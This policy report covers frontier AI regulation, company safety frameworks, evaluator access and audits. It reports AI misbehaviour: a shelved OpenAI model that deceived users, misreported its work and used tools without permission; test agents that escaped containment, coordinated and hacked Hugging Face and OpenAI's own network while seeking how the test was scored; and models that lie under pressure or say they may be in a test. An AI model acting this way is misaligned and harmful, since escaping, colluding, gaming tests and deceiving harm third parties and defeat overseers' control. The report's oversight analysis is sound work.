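Congress could override those laws directly. The FRONTIER Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If the FRONTIER Act took effect in early 2027, the suspension would last until early 2030 and could block the first two years of Illinois's audits, which start in 2028. The effect on public safety would depend on what federal audits replaced them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. When Obernolte and Trahan released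 their draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Who would gain from regulation

In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies asked the government for rules. Smaller developers and other critics suspect such rules would protect the companies asking for them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights threaten their business. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easier to adapt.

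Regulation can favour large companies because many of its costs do not grow with the size of the business. If audits, lawyers and testing staff cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of $50 billion. Some requirements could also rule out a rival's whole business model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so it might be unable to comply with a kill-switch law.

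The strength of this argument depends on the bill. The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, targets large developers, so its costs would fall mainly on established companies. The argument is stronger against Warner's July bill, because its definition could cover a small company that modifies someone else's model. A rule can also be worth having even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

Self-regulation is the main alternative. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who disagrees with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, wants the industry to develop its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. This would use the companies' expertise but also let them decide what counts as safe enough.

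Critics reply that the companies would be assessing themselves. One critic, Ben Lorica, is a technology writer who is wary of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Lorica (2026) argues in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that self-assessment is not enough, but he doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand the models. He therefore favours private testing, but warns that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and many bad ones received top grades. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested products against independent standards for more than a century. Under the accord, the companies have agreed to meet regularly and set the safety standards themselves.

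## Whether companies have kept their safety promises

AI companies made two large sets of safety promises before the White House accord of September 2026, and researchers have had time to check them. The record is mixed. Some companies never published documents they had promised, and others released models in ways that seem to conflict with their own policies. Four leading developers also weakened their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. In many other cases, companies have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they kept their promises.

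### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to:

- have staff and outsiders test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
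- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- study social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

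The companies said they would start immediately, but they set no deadlines. Some promises were specific, such as limiting access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed them for their jobs. Others were too vague to test, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The first seven companies also said that their promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company could now argue that newer laws have replaced some of them.

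In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

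The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. But Wang and colleagues gave points only where they found evidence, and companies have good reason to hide their security measures from potential thieves. A zero may therefore reflect secrecy rather than poor security. The promise was also a poor fit for some signatories because they mostly do not develop models.

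Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a missing document breaches only that commitment. The scores could also be too generous, because they rely on what companies wrote about themselves. The study is better evidence about companies' openness than about their conduct, so its main recommendation is that future commitments should require companies to publish proof that others can check.

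### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included the first seven White House signatories as well as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China and xAI. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define the thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable. In the most extreme cases, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

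Unlike the White House commitments, this promise had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published the required document. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR. Its list leaves out six of the original sixteen: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. METR may not have counted every document that these companies consider a framework. But Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, are among the industry's clearest examples of broken promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms that neither had a framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

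Most frameworks consist of rules that require certain safeguards if a model has certain abilities. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat would be "Critical", and OpenAI would need safeguards even during development.

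METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each common element:

| Element | Number of frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
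| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

The table shows only that a framework mentions an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much the companies had committed to. It scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have written much better frameworks by copying one another.

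These scores measure what companies promised, not what they did, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its word and may mean that it promised very little. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they used as models have had decades of practice.

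### Google's Deep Think and xAI's limit on lying

Two disputes show what happens when a framework contains a more definite promise. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, is the main account of both. She writes for the Midas Project, the group behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, so her account is partly an argument for one side.

Google's framework required new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from about 45% for the previous version of Deep Think. That looks like a material increase in performance.

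When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

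If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise, because the words Gallagher quotes require evaluation and do not mention publication, but outsiders cannot check the tests without seeing them. Google also had to publish a transparency report if the update counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model under California's SB 53. Meta was later more open about a similar mode. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes separate tests of the extended-reasoning mode and concludes that it stayed within the same risk levels as the ordinary model.

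The case against xAI is stronger. By the Seoul deadline, it had published only a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. It published the full version on 20 August 2025, six months late. That version set an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie under pressure. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, xAI said it was following the framework.

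About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. A limit also does little to constrain a company that can exempt a model that has failed the test. But the framework gave xAI some discretion, since a passage that METR quotes covers thresholds that the company "may utilize". A court might have found that wording too weak to enforce, and SB 53 was not yet in force.

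xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. That complied with the rule, but the rule lets xAI release a model that lies in almost half of its answers on the test.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important change was at Anthropic, which had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by Firstpost, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

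Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates the company's own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has promised to meet some of these recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

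Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in a blog post. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but could not prove that it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and some safeguards that later models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. In particular, a RAND report had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

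Competition mattered too. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put staff under great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think they had given in. A company that tests its own models has a reason to misread the results if they could force it to pause. His account is therefore a serious argument against strict pause rules when companies do their own testing, and equally an argument for having someone else do it.

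Anthropic replaced the old promise with two new publications. It will issue risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of them. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade its own progress. The company says these goals are not hard commitments.

Many observers considered this a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic had broken its commitments but credited it for doing so openly, which he thought better than quietly ignoring them later. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document. It also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals continued. By that account, it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, but people had valued the promise because it was supposed to hold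 even when stopping would hurt the company.

The Seoul commitments are a bigger problem for Anthropic. It can revise its own policy, but at Seoul it promised two governments that it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The promise made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could still keep it, but its new policy no longer guarantees that it will.

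### A wider retreat, and a promise kept

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. If several companies have such a clause, one company lowering its standards can give the others a reason to lower theirs.

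For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that download them choose their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

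Mistral's objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one that rewards companies for stopping users from removing safeguards, because a company that publishes its weights can do little to stop them. But releasing open weights does not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it promised at Seoul, and Meta wrote one while it was releasing open models. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, which gave companies a chance to supply missing evidence.

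Another objection is that the grades depend heavily on who awards them. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers also decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

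There is also evidence that companies sometimes follow their frameworks even when this hinders their work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including software that blocks dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical". *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company moved Astra into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation.

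OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra about a month later and classified it as Critical. The release did not necessarily breach the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The episode shows that a company's own framework can interrupt its work, at least briefly.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the two leading developers now keep their voluntary promises and legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect. Anthropic could therefore drop the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document it had written for regulators.

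Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The Future of Life Institute reads it more favourably, saying it links each level to safety arguments that Anthropic must make. Either way, the more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy. California's attorney general could still argue that the voluntary policy is part of the company's framework, but would have to persuade a court.

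OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the new document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. In it, the company promises to assign each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

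OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, this older framework does not assess loss of control, so those assessments cannot fully replace the missing tiers. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it kept its promise to assign them, but its public reports may still have left out something that SB 53 requires. This complaint is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which depended on an ambiguous sentence, because the attorney general could ask OpenAI for the tiers and the dates it assigned them.

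The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces deception law, which can cover promises outside these frameworks if they are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the agency's investigation of AI companies could turn system cards and incident logs into evidence. A broken promise about the future is harder to punish than a false claim about current practice, because the company may have meant the promise when it made it.

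xAI's limit on lying shows another difficulty. To win a case over Grok Code Fast 1, the FTC would have to show that the limit mattered to the programmers who chose the model, many of whom had probably never heard of it. Deception law protects customers, while the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order that forbids further deception and imposes new duties, then seek penalties if the company violates the order. In 2012, for example, it finalised an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company can largely avoid this risk by announcing that it is dropping a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

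## Who reviews a model before release

How strict a safety framework is in practice depends on who judges whether a model meets it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, most of those people work for the company. Employees run the tests and write the assessments, and executives usually decide whether the model passes. Outsiders usually take part at the company's invitation.

### How the three companies decide

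According to OpenAI's 2025 update to its review procedure, staff first run automated tests to see whether a new model might have crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. They also look for further evidence, for example by asking experts to try to misuse the model. Staff then write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model.

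Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only advises. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. In its newer compliance document, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could change that conclusion. The company "may" consult outside experts but does not have to.

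OpenAI's board can overrule the company's executives. The board's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after it accepted several conditions, including that this committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds allowed it. Outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses this power. In November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its proceedings were confidential and would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. By contrast, biosafety committees at NIH-funded institutions must now publish their minutes.

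The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

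Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote up a model's capabilities and safeguards, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether to release it. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to release beforehand, but they did not need the consent of either. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors, so they could eventually replace a board that tolerated reckless releases, though probably not in time to stop a particular launch.

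At Google DeepMind, people outside the development team run some of the safety tests and keep the questions from the developers, so the developers cannot train a model to pass them. The results go to internal councils of senior staff. If a model has reached one of the dangerous capability levels in Google's framework, a governance body must accept a safety case, which is a written argument that the safeguards are adequate, before general release. This requirement gives Google's reviewers more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but they work for Google, and the 2025 versions of the framework gave no specific role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

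The table compares these bodies with the committees that review university research.

| Body | Members | Timing | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | At least five, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Before the study starts | Yes |
| Biosafety committee | At least five, including two outsiders | Before riskier experiments start | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Mainly before release | No |
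| OpenAI's board committee | Directors of the foundation | Oversight of release decisions | Yes |
| Anthropic's two decision-makers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Before release | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Google staff | Before release and some large-scale internal use | Yes, at the framework's capability levels |

University officials can cancel a study that an ethics board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. Members of the ethics board may not vote on their own projects. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or helps make the final safety decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI's leaders can release a model against the advice of their advisory group unless the company's board steps in.

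Company reviewers have one advantage over an ethics board, because they can study the model itself while the board has only a plan. University committees are not fully independent either, since most of their members usually work for the institution, and commercial boards earn fees from the companies whose studies they review. Adding one or two outsiders to a company's committee would therefore achieve little if executives could still ignore the committee.

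### The model that OpenAI shelved

Internal review sometimes stops a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

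Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership. In explaining it, Jain did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether the board's committee took part. Outsiders could confirm that the model did not appear in October and that OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. They could not repeat the tests without access to the unreleased model.

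They also could not look up the standard that the model had failed. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI's published risk tiers mainly describe what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack by itself, while Jain objected to how this model tended to behave.

The decision is still good evidence that safety staff have some influence. OpenAI gave up a more capable product while it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, a rivalry described in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, the faults that Jain described, including misreporting its work, would also have bothered customers. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that endangers other people. OpenAI came closer to that test with GPT-6 Astra, which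 it released with extra safeguards after saying that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, outside testers examined whether the model could work independently for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Companies share their models voluntarily, and an early version may differ from the one customers receive.

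Such tests can contradict a company's account, but the results are often hard to interpret. In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published its findings on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved significantly less than earlier ones, but it also stated more often that it might be in a test, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real. On tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, Argon scored above the human baselines and close to the maximum, so those tests can no longer measure how much further its ability extends.

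Companies may also ask evaluators to change what they publish. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the dangers of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI read METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR agreed to this minor edit, which readers know about only because METR disclosed it. METR also said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

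In autumn 2026 the two leading developers offered independent evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups may see similar things, but METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order changes, and a bank cannot send them away.

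Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. The four will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

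Transluce published detailed terms for its review at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will see selected tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and safety case documents. They can also study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access.

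| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks |
| Control of the report | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Not specified in the announcement | No published results on internal-only models |
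| Payment | METR's general policy is to take no payment for evaluations | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce has some protection against pressure. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

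Delaying publication of an assessor's findings can be reasonable. In September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before the public hears of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies time to fix software flaws too, because announcing a flaw early helps attackers. This reason for delay is much weaker if the finding is that a company skipped a test, since nobody could exploit that information.

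Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and found it plausible that OpenAI had met its commitments under the White House accord, but concluded that it had not met Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on the facts and describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had still not fulfilled the pledge by late November, but it could yet do so, as Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

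### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for judging such arrangements. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
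- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's word and can assess risks across the whole company.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Transluce pilot looks like level 1, because it covers one set of tests and OpenAI chooses most of the material. METR's work at Anthropic could reach level 2 if METR also examines security, management decisions and internal use, and can check what Anthropic's employees tell it. "Employee-like" access does not guarantee this, since many employees at a large company see only a small part of it.

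An audit can also go out of date quickly, because a company may change a model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold. They recommend new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, combined with automated monitoring.

To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods between audit and industry jobs, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could expel bad ones. OpenAI's new programme has rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, but each developer still chooses its own evaluators. Illinois's audit law, which AVERI supported as a bill, will not change that. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, though a large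 auditing industry could hardly run on donations.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work and influence if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, but they are right that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret, so more public disclosure cannot fully replace an inspection. Secrecy can also protect the auditors' methods. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind could not see the evaluator's test questions, which made it harder to prepare a model for them.

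### Models at work before release

Most of these reviews happen in the lead-up to a launch, when a developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), by two MIT researchers, explains why this internal use can be riskier than public use. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. A customer's chatbot normally can't do any of this on the developer's computers.

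Developers increasingly use these models to build the next ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Kwon and Casper argue that the public has a stake in internal use even if every released model is safe, because that use affects what companies release later and how soon. An undetected fault in an internal model could also carry over into its successor.

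Reviews tied to a launch work poorly for models used inside a company. Public products usually come in distinct versions, but engineers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new systems, with no obvious date for a fresh review. Customers and outside researchers cannot report problems with a model they have never seen. Laws in California and New York address the decision to use a model internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that both refer to using it "extensively" without defining the word. A company could let a few hundred engineers use a new model and argue that this was not extensive use.

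Direct evidence shows that internal safeguards have been weaker than those on public models. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models lacked the public versions' monitoring and filters when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. OpenAI said of its own intrusion that it had deliberately left safeguards off. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that missing internal safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, although he did not say which (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan does not appear hostile to the industry, since he had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

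These incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how engineers' everyday AI tools are set up. Testers have a good reason to turn off a model's refusals, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which lets staff notice when a test goes wrong. Monitoring also has to work once it is switched on, and Gioino reports that OpenAI's failed to flag what its agents were doing.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and did not restart one large run until 28 August, under stricter security. Staff must now test the alignment of Astra and similar models before internal use, and a bad result can block that use. OpenAI also says it monitors everything these models do, including their written reasoning. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. That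 helps explain why a company might have been tempted to skip it. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported, although its own models' intrusions had become public only weeks earlier. It gave a stronger answer in October by granting METR's staff access that could let them check such assurances from inside. In 2025, Google extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses, mainly for models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control.

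Of these measures, OpenAI's test before internal use is closest in timing to a biosafety committee's review, because it can stop the work before it begins. But OpenAI's own staff run the test and decide what counts as a pass. The company's compliance document covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Transluce will be able to examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it may report those findings only to the company and its board committee.

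## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of existing law

Weak internal controls can hurt people outside a company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No employee had told them to, and nobody was injured. State officials and lawyers have since had to work out which existing laws cover such an event.

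### What happened between May and July

Two documents published on 26 August give most of the known facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the company's timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is an outside study by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

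| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the system and restarts its hacking tests, and agents soon get out again |
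| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face login details and break into its servers |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its tests to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their safeguards. The attack came mainly from a research model that the company never meant to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

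OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were trying to get a better score, but the attack did not improve it. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI said that its own customers' data was not affected.

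Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was connected to the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI can more easily claim that its monitoring worked if its own alert came first.

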